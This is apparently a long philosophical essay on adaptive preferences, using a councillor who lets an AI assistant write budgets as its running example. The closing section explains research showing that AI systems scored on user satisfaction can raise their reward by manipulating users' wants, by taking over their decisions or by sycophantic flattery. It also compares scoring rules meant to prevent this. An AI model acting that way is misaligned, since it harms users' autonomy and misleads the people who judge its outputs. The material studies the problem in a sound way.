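Her example is Lydia, a lawyer and a woman of colour. Lydia straightens her hair, buys expensive clothes and acts more agreeable than she feels, because people then treat her as competent and give her better cases. If autonomy means taking the opportunities for success that her society offers, the ideal of autonomy implies that Lydia should follow norms that keep women like her subordinate. If autonomy means living as an equal would live in a just society, the ideal implies that she should ignore those norms and accept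 losing the benefits of following them. If autonomy requires only that better options exist, the ideal gives her no guidance.

Defenders of these accounts can reply that the accounts describe Lydia's situation and don't tell her how to live, just as a doctor who says that somebody can't walk isn't advising her to try. Khader's other criticism is harder to answer. People usually oppose coercion because it violates autonomy, so if a person with few options has less autonomy, this objection gives the least protection to those who already have the least power. Stoljar replies that her view supports giving women more options, not forcing them to choose differently. Khader points out that governments often have to coerce some people to create an option for others. For instance, the philosopher Clare Chambers has argued for banning breast implants so that nobody will expect women to have large breasts.

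Khader also worries that counting opportunities as part of autonomy will hide losses. Lydia may have come to enjoy the beauty treatments. If a reform took them away and gave her new opportunities, a relational account could imply that she had become more autonomous, even though she had lost something she cared about. Khader sees no need to count opportunities this way, since we can say that Lydia lacks them without calling her less autonomous.

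Her suggestion has a further advantage. If we say that the woman who can't leave is disempowered, we describe what is wrong with her position and leave open whether she wants to stay. Relational accounts come closest to revealing a loss of power behind contentment because they are also based partly on a person's position, including whether the person has alternatives and what they would lose by using them.

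### What would she want if she knew both lives?

Another approach keeps the person's own wishes as the final standard but corrects them first. The economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show in their behaviour from their true preferences. According to Nussbaum, he took true preferences to be the ones people would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in the state of mind "most conducive to rational choice".

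She thinks this last condition rests on an unstated view about what is good. Vasanti was afraid of her husband, and Jayamma was used to thinking that unfairness was a woman's lot. Neither seems to have been in a good state for choosing. But if we require that people be free from fear, hierarchy and a low opinion of themselves, we have already decided that these things are bad.

The philosopher Richard Brandt tried to avoid this problem with what he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly confronts the relevant facts, with no pressure from authority, no rewards and no language that praises or condemns. Brandt counts a desire as rational if it survives this process. One of his examples is a man who grew up poor during the Depression and is now wealthy, but still eats stale bread and buys second-hand clothes, which makes his family unhappy. Brandt expects such a desire to weaken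 once the man understands where it came from. Nussbaum replies that we can't call his thrift exaggerated without a view about how much thrift is reasonable.

Brandt also wanted to remove aversions that people learn from their culture rather than from experience, such as contempt for rubbish collectors. Nussbaum answers that people may also learn their hatred of cruelty and their love of free speech from their culture, so a method that removed everything learned this way would remove too much.

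Giving someone the facts may also change little. The philosopher Susan Babbitt argues that the Deferential Wife might know everything relevant, imagine the alternatives vividly and still choose to defer, because her whole sense of who she is depends on being inferior to men. Perhaps she also needs experience, in which case we could ask what she would want after living both with and without liberty. John Stuart Mill thought that people who had lived both ways would prefer liberty.

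Connie Rosati's 1995 article *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* challenges this idea. Rosati argues that to know fully what a life is like, a person has to see it as someone living it would. What people notice and enjoy depends on their character, and different lives require different characters. The Deferential Wife can't learn what independence is like for an ambitious woman while keeping her own timid outlook. If she becomes ambitious, she no longer sees deference as she used to, and her memories won't fully restore the old view. There may be no single point of view from which she could compare the two lives fairly. Even if she lived both lives and reached a final judgment, she would have changed so much that her original self could reasonably ask why she should accept it.

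The philosopher Peter Railton's version answers part of this. He treats the informed person as an adviser who cares about her uninformed self, and asks what she would want that self to want. This makes the judgment more relevant to the actual wife, but the adviser still needs a fair view of both lives.

Rosati's objection is most damaging to theories that define a person's good as what she would want if she fully knew every life open to her. Smaller comparisons can still be useful evidence. The women near Mahabubnagar could compare their old habits with their new ones, and the councillor can do something similar, since she wrote budgets for years before the assistant arrived.

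The order of her experiences is a problem, because she tried the assistant last and may judge the earlier years by the standards she has now. Researchers could test for this by following two groups of councillors, one that starts with the assistant and then works without it, and one that does the reverse. If each group preferred whatever it had tried last, the result would mainly show that people get used to things. If both groups preferred choosing for themselves, the result would be much harder to dismiss.

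### Comparing the tests

The table shows how the main procedural and substantive tests apply to the councillor. Several of the substantive tests give little reason to fault her preference, because their designers were concerned with people who lacked food, safety or schooling.

| Account | Question | Answer for the councillor | Evidence needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elster | Did a known irrational process produce the preference? | Only if she belittles the choice because she has lost it | How her desire changed | The list of bad processes is incomplete |
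| Frankfurt | Does she approve of having this desire? | It is her own if she wholeheartedly approves of her indifference | Her considered view of it | The same influence may have shaped her approval |
| Christman | Would she have resisted the change, or does she reject its history now? | Perhaps not if she judges it year by year, but perhaps if she judges all three years together | A record of the changes and undistorted reflection on them | No settled way to identify distorting influences |
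| Mele | Did her values bypass her control over her own mind? | Probably not, since she read the rankings and argued about them | How the assistant influenced her | Abilities can weaken without being bypassed |
| Colburn | Does the influence work only while she is unaware of it? | Yes, if she trusts the budgets only because she can't get her own adopted | Her response to learning the cause | Open resignation passes |
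| Nussbaum | Has she given up a central capability? | Not while she can still write a budget and get a hearing | Whether this ability is real | Depends on a list that critics may reject |
| Khader | Is the preference inconsistent with basic flourishing, and would better conditions change it? | No, unless flourishing requires more say than she has | Her conditions, her reasons and the effect of improvements | Misses comfortable people and irreversible adaptation |
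| Begon | Did she lack a central capability when she formed the preference? | No, but a newly elected colleague might have | The real opportunities she had at the time | The list may shrink along with expectations |
| Terlazzo | Did she have good enough alternatives? | Yes, if she could realistically have kept writing budgets | Her option set while her preference was changing | Can't show that missing options caused the preference |
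| Oshana and Stoljar | Does she have real power to act differently? | Not if refusing the assistant would end her career | What happened to councillors who refused | May weaken the case against coercing people with few options |
| Westlund | Is she prepared to answer to critics? | Not if she can only cite the ranking | How she responds to residents | People can skilfully defend norms they have absorbed |
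| Informed preference | What would she want after full information and experience of both lives? | Unknown until she works without the assistant again | Trials in both orders | Experience changes the person who judges |

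## When should a contented person be believed?

Most of these tests put the burden of proof on the councillor. When she says she is happy to leave the budget to the assistant, philosophers look for something wrong with her preference. Yet people often adjust their wants to their circumstances, and we usually think well of them for it. We don't ask a man who gets over a woman who has married someone else to prove that his new feelings are his own.

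### The case for wanting less

The philosopher Donald Bruckner thinks many adaptive preferences are rational. As Hugh Breakey explains in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, Bruckner's test is whether the person would endorse her preference if she examined it. She need not have actually examined it, and how she acquired it matters little. Bruckner asks whether people could autonomously keep their preferences, not whether they acquired them autonomously, which was Elster's question. In *Colburn on Covert Influences* (2011), Bruckner also argues that Colburn fails to show anything wrong with preferences that covert influences have produced.

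Bruckner's test shares a weakness with Frankfurt's, since whatever changed a person's desires may also have changed what she endorses. What she endorses also depends on what she takes for granted when she reflects. A prisoner may endorse his fondness for a morning walk round the yard because it makes his days in prison better. He would be right, but we would learn nothing from his answer about whether he should be in prison. We would have to ask him instead whether he would still choose to walk in the yard if he were free to leave.

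Breakey draws on the Stoics and Epicureans, Greek schools which taught that happiness depends on having desires one can satisfy. He defends what he calls Hellenistic adaptation, in which a person finds that wanting something makes her unhappy, sees no prospect of getting it, and stops wanting it. She may do this by following a strict Stoic regimen, or half-consciously, by burning old photographs and telling herself to grow up.

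Breakey distinguishes this from other changes. A person may still want something but come to believe the desire is wrong. She may resign herself, either because nothing she does helps or because others have taught her that her wishes don't count. She may decide, like the fox, that the thing isn't worth having for anyone. Or she may develop a dislike of it that disappears as soon as she can have it. He thinks Nussbaum's and Sen's examples are mostly cases of resignation or of moral beliefs instilled by others. Vasanti, for instance, hated the abuse.

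A person who gives up a hopeless desire avoids disappointment, worries less about things she can't control and no longer feels the discomfort of wanting. She can also put her time and effort into something else she wants. So if the councillor really couldn't get her own budget adopted, she would be wise to stop wanting to.

Breakey thinks an adaptive preference gives a person genuine reasons to accept or refuse what others propose to do to her, but doesn't justify denying opportunities to anyone else. If the law keeps women out of paid work, a woman may sensibly stop wanting a career. But she would be wrong to conclude that her daughters shouldn't have one even after the law changes.

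Another difficulty is that a group may be able to get what none of its members can get alone. Suppose a thousand residents would like a say in the budget. None can get it by herself, so each gives up wanting it and is happier for it. If they had all gone on wanting it, they might have organized and won. Each adapted sensibly, given what the others were doing, but together they made the loss permanent. The Stoic advice is therefore safest for things nobody can change, such as old age, and riskiest for political power.

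### Would she take something better?

In *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017), the philosopher H. E. Baber doubts that most of the well-known cases involve adaptation. She thinks the women in them are making the best of poor options.

In Baber's reading, Vasanti would have most liked a home without beatings, then a home with occasional beatings, then no home. She believed only the last two were possible. She was wrong, because her family took her back, and she left her husband once she knew they would. Jayamma likewise saw what happened to other women at the kiln and concluded that protest would not help her. Baber considers this sound reasoning from the evidence Jayamma had.

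For contrast, Baber describes a 1973 bank robbery in Stockholm in which several employees held hostage in the vault became attached to the robbers. One of them, Kristin Ehnmark, telephoned the prime minister and begged him to let her leave with the robbers. She later said that people's values change in such a situation. Baber accepts this as a real change of preference, because the hostages were not eager to escape when they had the chance. She thinks such changes are rare among poor women, who tend to take better options when they believe those options are real.

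Baber applies the same idea to surveys in which women say that a husband may be justified in beating his wife. In Nigeria, the share who said so fell from 44 per cent in 2003 to 21 per cent in 2013, and in Benin it fell from 39 to 10 per cent over a similar period. She suspects that many women were describing local rules rather than their own values, and that those with more schooling had learned to tell the two apart. She may be right, but the figures would look the same if women had really approved of the beatings and then changed their minds.

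Baber's definition of a preference makes such changes hard to find. She says a person prefers one thing to another if they would choose it after due deliberation, with all the relevant information. By this definition, the women near Mahabubnagar preferred clean water before the government programme arrived, even if they had never thought about it. The fox also preferred the grapes all along, because he would have jumped for them if they had come within reach. Elster could accept all of this and still say that what the fox wanted and how he felt had changed.

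She also objects that Nussbaum is guessing at what Jayamma thought, but her own claim that Jayamma would eagerly accept a better job is a guess too. Still, the practical advice is good. If we don't know whether a woman has adapted or is settling for the best she can get, offering her a better job is more useful than trying to change her attitude, and her response will give us some evidence of which it is.

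### When disabled people say their lives are good

Contentment is harder to test when the person can't be offered an alternative. A woman born deaf may say she is glad to be deaf, and doctors may have no way to let her try hearing, so her listeners have to decide whether to believe her without that test.

In her *Precis of The Minority Body*, Elizabeth Barnes argues that physical disability by itself makes a life neither better nor worse. She allows that it may often or even always cause some harm, and that it makes some people's lives worse in combination with other things. Many disabled people say they value being disabled. Barnes thinks we are usually not justified in explaining this away as adaptation, and that the habit of doing so is a testimonial injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for giving someone's word too little credit because of prejudice.

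Barnes argues that people have a bad record of judging the lives of minorities. For example, they once considered it common sense that gay people were worse off than straight people. She adds that the appeal to adaptation proves too much, because anyone could use it to dismiss a gay man who says he is happy to be gay.

Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*, wants to defend trust in disabled people but finds these arguments weaker than they look. A sceptic who doesn't think being gay is bad has no reason to explain away a gay man's happiness. Barnes's appeal to past mistakes may also apply too broadly. It seems to require us to believe a hermit who doesn't want company and says he is missing nothing, which many people would hesitate to do.

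Marsh thinks the answer depends on what exactly the person claims. A deaf woman is an excellent authority on whether she is happy and whether she likes being deaf. She is a weaker authority on whether she would have been less happy with hearing, since she has lived only one of the two lives. A hearing man who insists that deafness would have made him miserable has the same problem. Marsh is most reluctant to take one person's word that disabled people in general are no worse off, because disabled people themselves disagree about this. For example, the writer Ellen Painter Dollar, who has a disorder that makes her bones break easily, says that no amount of wisdom or love makes the disorder itself good.

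Marsh also cites a survey of people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed. Fifty-eight per cent did not want doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped, but they may still have been happy. The survey's title refers to a "happy majority", and a person can enjoy her life without wanting doctors to prolong it by every means.

Marsh's best argument is that if adaptation makes disabled people's reports unreliable, it should make everyone's unreliable, because all human minds work in much the same way. People in general adapt to bad jobs, failed plans and the certainty of death. A sceptic who still trusts his own contentment is therefore being selective. He may reply that he distrusts everyone's, but few people are willing to go that far. Marsh adds that when we are unsure, we should be slow to disbelieve people, because disbelief risks causing pain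 and showing disrespect.

The distinction between kinds of claim also applies to the councillor. We should believe her when she says she is happy with the assistant. She is also in a fairly good position to say that she was no happier before, because, unlike the deaf woman, she has lived both ways. But if she says that she still has as much influence over the budget as ever, her feelings give her no special authority, because her influence is a fact about the council that a colleague with the minutes might know better. Similarly, we should believe a wheelchair user who says she is delighted with her life, but her delight doesn't show that she can get into the library.

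### When somebody else gains from the contentment

In 2017, Dale Dorsey called adaptive preferences a red herring. In his view, an adaptive preference may have something wrong with it, but the fault is not that it is adaptive.

Two familiar examples support him. The disappointed opera singer adapted without any fault or harm, while the rich man who ruined his health by drinking had faulty preferences without having adapted to anything. It is therefore hard to see why adaptation should be what we object to.

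*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, a reply to Dorsey, concedes that only some adaptive preferences are a problem but argues that those involve a distinctive error in reasoning, in which people change the meaning of the reasons that support their new preference. Suppose the councillor always wanted budgets to be fair, by which she meant that the poorer parts of town got their share. Now she calls the assistant's budgets fair because it ranks every proposal by the same method. She would say she still cares about fairness, and might not notice that she has changed what she means by it. This is a mistake, but people also make it when nobody has closed off any of their options, so Dorsey may not have to concede much.

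Cases in which somebody profits are a harder test. Breakey imagines Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis relentlessly as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her talent. As an adult, Amy loves tennis for the exercise, the competition and her own skill, and would feel a real loss if she had to stop. Her preference is manufactured, meaning that another party produced it to further its own objective.

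Dorsey can accept that Amy's love of tennis deserves respect now and that her parents were wrong to coerce her. But her parents might defend themselves by pointing out how much she loves the game. If Amy had discovered tennis by herself, her love of it would have been a good reason to pay for lessons. Here it still gives her a good reason to play, but it doesn't excuse the coercion, because the coercion produced it.

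Something similar would happen if the landlord took flats A and B off the market to let them to richer tenants, waited until his tenant had grown fond of C, and then asked her to sign a long lease there. Perhaps she should sign it, since she likes C and has nowhere better to go. But he can't use her signature as proof that he treated her well, because he took away her other options himself.

Dorsey could reply again that the landlord is at fault, not the preference. That seems right, but the idea of adaptation is still useful, because once we know a preference is adaptive, we have reason to ask who removed the options and what they gained. If a fire had destroyed A and B, the tenant would have adapted in the same way, but nobody could have used her contentment as an excuse. A landlord who profits from contented tenants also has a motive to make them content as cheaply as possible, so we should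 give their contentment least weight when he cites it.

### Questioning a preference without overriding it

Anyone who doubts other people's contentment risks presuming to know better than they do how they should live. *Amartya Sen as paternalist*, published by the IEA, a British free-market think tank, makes this complaint about Sen's use of adaptive preferences. Other critics worry more about condescension towards particular groups. An essay in The Philosopher quotes researchers who write that teenage girls in Vietnam are unable to "imagine expressing their own opinions". Such accounts can lead readers to doubt whether the girls make choices at all.

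In *Minds of Their Own*, the philosopher Uma Narayan (2002) describes two stereotypes that Western feminists often have of other women. A "prisoner of patriarchy" suffers customs that others impose on her entirely against her will. A "dupe of patriarchy" has accepted those customs so completely that she no longer sees what is wrong with them. Narayan thinks many women are neither, because they bargain with the customs they live under.

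She discusses the women of the Pirzada, a Sufi community in Delhi, who veiled and lived in seclusion. They disliked much about this life, including the limits on their movements and schooling, but accepted it because they couldn't otherwise have the respectability it gave them. A government that treated them as prisoners might ban the veil and expect thanks, while one that treated them as dupes might ban it and ignore their complaints. In both cases, the ban would take away the respectability they had reasons to want, without giving them another way to get it.

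Narayan's argument is a reason for the state not to override women's choices, but it doesn't show that their bargain was fair, because someone can bargain skilfully from a very weak position. Khader accounts for both points by asking people for their reasons before deciding what to change. If the Pirzada women said that they wanted respect and schooling, the outsider's job would be to help them get both.

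Begon's distinction between well-being and justice also makes it easier to question a preference politely, because it doesn't imply that anyone is irrational. But in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, Begon (2020) still calls all adaptive preferences non-autonomous, which some people would find insulting.

Chambers (2007), in *Sex, Culture, and Justice*, argues that the state should sometimes go further. She thinks an injustice is likely when people choose something that disadvantages them and others have influenced them to choose it, and that this can warrant state intervention. Her argument is strongest when one person's choice adds to the pressure on others to do the same, as with breast implants, which she would ban. Even so, a ban would override some women who want implants for reasons of their own, and the state would owe them a justification beyond the claim that they don't know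 their own minds.

The councillor's colleagues have many options short of a ban. They could ask her why she stopped writing budgets, show her what the assistant ranked low, or offer her staff to help draft a budget. She would still be free to carry on as before.

A rule that every councillor must write her own reasons for each major cut would interfere more. But it wouldn't be paternalistic if its purpose was to protect residents, because paternalism means interfering with someone for her own good. A councillor's contentment can settle how she spends her evenings, but how much attention she owes the residents who elected her doesn't depend on whether she is content.

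### Has she lost anything if she is happy?

Suppose we believe everything the councillor says about her feelings and she stays content for the rest of her life. Whether losing influence was bad for her then depends on what makes a life go well. It may also depend on whether she would take the influence back. She may have lost all interest and would turn it down. Or she may be someone who would still choose to write the budget if she could get it adopted, but no longer minds that she can't. The table shows what four theories of well-being imply in each case.

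| Theory | What makes a life go well | Is the loss bad for her in itself if she has lost interest? | Is it bad for her in itself if she would still choose to write budgets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Pleasure and the absence of pain | No | No |
| Desire theory that counts only felt desires | Getting what one wants | No | No |
| Baber's preference theory | Getting what one would choose with full information | No | Yes |
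| Objective list that includes control | Having certain goods, whether or not one wants them | Yes | Yes |

A hedonist can still have a good reason to want the councillor to keep her power, because the assistant might go wrong later. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each year that it will start to produce budgets that make people in the town miserable. The chance of this happening at least once in twenty years is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent. If the councillor has forgotten how to write a budget by then, people will suffer for longer. But if the assistant never goes wrong, the hedonist has to say that she lost nothing by giving up her power.

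If a desire theorist counted the councillor's strong past desire to decide the budget herself as frustrated, he would also have to say that a contented surgeon is worse off because she wanted to drive trains when she was six. Most people's lives would contain hundreds of such frustrations.

Baber shows how a theory that relies on people's own preferences can do better. She likes bread and strong cheese but gave them up to control her weight, and no longer craves them. This is better than craving them and going without, but it would be better still to eat them without gaining weight, and she would if she could. If only felt desires mattered, losing the craving would do her as much good as satisfying it. Baber can therefore say that the councillor who would still choose to write budgets is worse off than she could be, however calm she feels, but can't say this of the councillor who has really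 lost interest, whose preferences have changed as the Stockholm hostages' did.

Of these theorists, only the one with an objective list can say that losing control was bad for her even then, and he has to explain why control belongs on the list. Breakey offers some support, although he is defending adaptation. People who can do nothing to improve their situation tend to become passive and unhappy instead of contentedly adjusting their desires. He takes this as a hint that everyone needs control over some parts of life. But the councillor runs her own household and chooses her friends, so she may have all the control this argument shows that people need.

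An older objection to objective lists is that it seems odd to call something good for a person if it doesn't appeal to her at all. Some philosophers therefore think that a good life consists of enjoying things that are worth enjoying. On this mixed view, the councillor's old fights over the budget were good for her because they were worthwhile and she enjoyed them. Her life now may be just as good if she spends the time on her friends or on residents' problems, and worse if she spends it half-watching television. Even a theorist with a plain objective list can say that she is better off if she gained more in friendship than she lost in control.

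### Could a slave become free by wanting less?

A person can lose freedom as well as well-being. In a 1958 lecture, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin described freedom as the absence of obstacles to fulfilling one's desires. In the introduction to a 1969 collection of his essays, he admitted that this was a mistake. Under that definition, a slave could become free by ceasing to want whatever his master denied him, and a tyrant could free his subjects by conditioning them to want only what he allowed.

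The Stoic Epictetus, a former slave, accepted something close to this. In a passage Breakey quotes, he advises anyone who wants to be free to wish for nothing "which depends on others". Breakey thinks this gives a person real control over her life, since nobody can then rule her by granting or refusing what she wants. Berlin agreed that a person may become happier or more secure by learning to want only what she can get, but he denied that this increases her political freedom, because her master can still do everything to her that he could before.

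Berlin corrected this by counting the options open to a person whether or not she wants them. He compared them to doors. A person is freer when more doors are open to her, when they are open wider and when they lead to more important places, even if she prefers to stay where she is. By this measure, the tenant who has come to prefer flat C is less free than she was, however sincerely she likes it, because she has lost two options.

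The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit thinks that Berlin's argument supports a stronger conclusion than Berlin drew. In a 2011 article, he imagines a prisoner who wants to leave, can't, and comes to want to stay. Like Berlin, he thinks it absurd that the prisoner has made himself free this way, so freedom requires that the options he doesn't want are open too. Pettit then supposes that a guard controls every door, and the prisoner flatters him until he leaves them all open. If open doors were enough for freedom, the prisoner would have made himself free by flattery, which Pettit finds as absurd as making himself free by adaptation. He concludes that a person is free only if the options are open and nobody else has the power to close them at will. He calls this freedom as non-domination.

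That would explain what bothers us about the landlord who happens to give his tenant the flat she likes best. She has what she wants, and he may even let her choose next year, but only for as long as he feels like it.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think Berlin's kind of account can explain this without Pettit's addition. A tenant who has to flatter the landlord can choose any flat, but she can't choose a flat and also tell him what she thinks of him. If we count such combinations of actions, she has fewer options than a tenant with a secure lease. On this view, how much freedom she loses depends on how likely the landlord is to punish her. Pettit thinks she is unfree even if the landlord is so kind that he would never punish her.

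They agree on the main point here, that a person can't recover her freedom by ceasing to want it. They can say this about the councillor without doubting her happiness or finding fault with how she formed her preference. If her party would drop her for writing her own budget, she is less free than she was, even if she would never want to write one. Whether this harms her is a further question. Someone who thinks only happiness matters will say it doesn't, while someone who thinks people have a right to such freedom can say the party wronged her, however content she is.

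If the councillor can still dismiss the assistant whenever she likes, by Pettit's standard it doesn't dominate her any more than an accountant would. The residents may be in a different position. Suppose the company that supplies the assistant can change how it ranks proposals, and neither the residents nor the councillor could find out or stop it. Then the company has power over the residents' budget, even if it never uses that power and everyone in town is pleased with the results.

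## How could AI systems change what people want, and can they be built not to?

The company behind the councillor's assistant could gain power over the budget without changing what anyone in town wants. But AI systems can also change what people want, in at least three ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

### Lost options, unused skills and easy wants

Suppose a clinic replaces its receptionists with an AI system that assigns each patient to a doctor. Patients can no longer ask for the doctor they know, and after a year many have stopped caring whom they see. Like the fox, they no longer want what they can't have. A new rule at the front desk could have had the same effect without any AI.

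A skill can also fade from disuse. A man who has always planned his family's holidays lets an AI assistant do it one year, and then every year. Nothing stops him from planning the next trip himself, so at first he has lost no options. But he gets out of practice, planning begins to look like hard work, and eventually he no longer wants to do it.

Whether this is an adaptive preference depends on whether he lost the ability or the wish first. If the ability went first, an option had closed to him, and his case is much like the fox's. If he lost interest first because he preferred to spend his evenings with his children, he let go of a skill he no longer wanted. Even then, the loss may matter. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, cites Ferdman, who treats the loss of human capacities as a structural threat to people's flourishing.

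The last possibility is that a system changes people's wants because this raises its score. Developers often train AI systems by scoring what they do and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score measures how satisfied the user is, the system can raise it by giving her more of what she wants or by leading her to want something that is easier to provide. Training rewards both. A system that can score higher by changing people's preferences has an influence incentive.

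This is closer to manipulation than to sour grapes. The user may never have lost an option, and her new preference is manufactured, like Amy's love of tennis. Amy's parents had a plan, but a system can manufacture a preference without one. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) count a system's influence as intentional if the system has an incentive to influence something and does so. This definition lets them discuss manipulation without deciding what, if anything, goes on in the system's mind.

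### How changing someone can raise the score

Much of the formal work on AI systems' incentives to influence people dates from before 2025, when researchers were thinking mainly about recommender systems, which choose the videos and posts people see. The most general treatment is *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024).

A reward function is a rule that gives each action a score. Developers usually assume that a person has one such rule, which stays the same, but Carroll and colleagues let it change. In their model, a person's state of mind includes anything that affects how she judges an action, such as her preferences, beliefs and moods. Each action by the system can alter the world and her state of mind, so she may give the same action a low score today and a high one next month. Designers then have to choose which of her judgments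 should count.

The paper's main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy videos. The system loses 100 points for showing him the first one. But that video turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and he then gives 100 points to each further one. If the system interacts with him for more than two rounds, it gets the most points by showing him conspiracy videos every time.

In an invented example that relates more directly to the loss of power, a user has to make the same kind of decision in each of five rounds. Her assistant can either support her while she decides or decide for her. At first she values deciding for herself, but after the assistant decides for her once, she comes to value having someone else decide.

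| Her wishes | Score for support | Score for takeover |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 6 | 2 |
| After one takeover | 3 | 10 |

If designers score each round by the wishes she has when the assistant acts, constant support earns 6 points every round. Constant takeover earns 2 points in the first round, because she still wants to decide for herself, but 10 in every later round.

| Round | Total with constant support | Total with constant takeover |
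|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 18 | 22 |
| 4 | 24 | 32 |
| 5 | 30 | 42 |

The two policies have earned the same number of points after two rounds, and takeover is ahead from then on. Taking over earlier also earns more points. An assistant that supported her once and then took over would earn 38 points, compared with 34 for one that waited until the third round.

Her initial resistance protects her only for a while. Over n rounds, constant takeover wins if

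2 + 10(n − 1) > 6n

which is true whenever n is greater than 2. If she hated the first takeover so much that she scored it at −30, takeover would still win after more than ten rounds. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases in which a person's wishes can change once and can't change back. If the average score available after the change is higher than the best average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always score highest by bringing the change about.

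Whether takeover was good for her depends on which of her wishes we consult.

| Wishes used to judge all five rounds | Constant support | Constant takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Her first wishes | 30 | 10 |
| Her later wishes | 15 | 50 |

The woman would choose support at first, but takeover once her wishes had changed. Carroll and colleagues call this kind of situation normatively ambiguous, because no policy is best by all the wishes the person could come to have.

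They also point out that we can't judge from the numbers alone whether the influence was bad. Suppose the user is an anxious perfectionist who checks every household bill three times. She resists automatic payments, tries them for a month and is relieved to be rid of the job. Her scores could be the same, yet most people would say that the assistant had helped her. To tell the two women apart, we would have to know things the scores leave out, such as whether each woman can still take the decisions back and who gains if she doesn't.

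### Do real systems have this incentive?

The model shows that an incentive can exist, but it doesn't measure how often real systems act on it. Bob and the user above are invented, and how closely their cases resemble real ones depends on how developers score a system.

Recommender systems trained for long-term engagement use a score much like the one that gave takeover 42 points. It counts clicks from users as they are when they click, including users whom earlier recommendations have changed.

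Chatbots are a looser match. Developers commonly train them with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the training favours the kind they prefer. Because people judge an answer after reading it, Carroll and colleagues compare this to scoring by a person's final wishes. Under that rule, changing the user can raise the score immediately. A single takeover would earn 10 points from the wishes it produced, while support would earn 6. The researchers think this may help explain sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, since flattery can win over the person judging.

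But they also list this kind of training among the short-sighted methods. If people rate one answer at a time, the training can't reward a model for gradually changing someone over several months. The incentive in the invented example would be stronger if developers scored whole relationships, for instance by whether users came back.

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) widened the question from what people click on to how they live with an AI assistant. Their paper, *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, argues that people's preferences are not stable, fixed in advance or independent of their dealings with AI, though developers have usually assumed they are. They expected AI's influence on preferences to grow as systems became more personalised and did more for their users. Systems that remember and adapt to a user are harder to replace, and systems that carry out tasks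 for her give her more reasons to depend on them. They also noted that the question had received surprisingly little empirical attention.

### Eight ways to keep score

If the problem is that the assistant is scored by wishes it can change, designers could score it differently. Carroll and colleagues compare eight scoring rules and find a fault in each. The table applies these rules to the invented user, assuming she would have kept her first wishes if the assistant had left her alone.

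| What designers score | Choice in the example | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Her wishes at the time | Takeover, 42 to 30 | Often rewards changing her |
| Her wishes at the end | Takeover, 50 to 30 | Ignores what she wanted before the change |
| Her first wishes | Support, 30 to 10 | Can hold her to wishes she has outgrown |
| The wishes she would have had without the assistant | Support, 30 to 10 | Gives up on helping her to improve on them |
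| Her wishes at the time, with a ban on altering them | Support | May leave the assistant almost nothing to do |
| The next round only | Support, 6 to 2 | Rewards quick gains that do harm later |
| One set of wishes that designers consider correct | Depends on the set | Designers must decide what she should want |
| Any policy that none of her possible selves likes less than having no assistant | Depends on how she would manage alone | Often allows only inaction |

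If the assistant is scored by her first wishes, it gains nothing by making her easier to please, but those are only the wishes she had when somebody first measured them. Suppose she comes to the assistant after a year with a rival product that made all her decisions. By her first recorded wishes, a takeover now scores 10. If she later began to want to decide for herself again, the assistant would score highest by taking over until she lost interest in deciding. Measuring her wishes again from time to time may not help, because once she has changed back she will say that she wants the takeovers to continue.

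This rule doesn't always prevent influence either. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His assistant can push him into it, but this changes what he wants, because he hates living as a poet. An assistant that serves his original ambition will still keep him writing.

Looking only one round ahead works for the invented user because the first takeover loses 4 points and the gains come later, but it fails when the gains come first. For example, a misleading headline gets a click today but loses the reader's trust over the following weeks, so a system that looks only one round ahead will use it. YouTube explored systems that plan further ahead partly to avoid such clickbait.

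The last rule in the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It allows only policies that every possible self likes at least as much as having no assistant. It then rules out any policy that could be made better for one self without becoming worse for another. In Bob's case, the only policy left is to do nothing.

The rule can also be less protective than it sounds. Suppose the invented user would manage alone if she had no assistant, and that her first self would score this at 4 a round and her later self at 1, or 20 and 5 over five rounds. Constant takeover fails because her first self scores it at only 10. But an assistant that took over twice and supported her three times would pass, with 22 points from her first self and 29 from her later one, even though a single takeover is enough to change her. The rule counts how each self scores the assistant's actions, but not whether she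 minds turning into the other. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot directly express such a wish.

### Penalising change, or removing the reason for it

Two earlier proposals keep people's current wishes in the score but try to stop a system from benefiting when those wishes change. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, penalised a recommender for moving people away from the preferences they would otherwise have had. They scored each recommendation by the user's current preferences, by her initial ones, and by the ones she would have developed if a program had shown her items at random. They used the random program as a rough stand-in for having no recommender.

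With the three scores weighted equally, the invented assistant would get 42 + 10 + 10 = 62 points for takeover and 30 + 30 + 30 = 90 for support. So the penalty works here, but takeover would again score higher if designers gave each of the two added scores less than 0.3 times the weight of the first.

Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users, whose preferences tended to move towards whatever was easier to satisfy. Without a penalty, the system that planned ahead pushed users towards the same narrow range of tastes. Its recommendations scored 7.49 for engagement when judged by the preferences users had at the time, but −0.08 when judged by their initial preferences. With the penalty, the first score fell to 5.28 and the second rose to 6.21. The method worked almost as well when the system had to learn from past clicks how preferences change.

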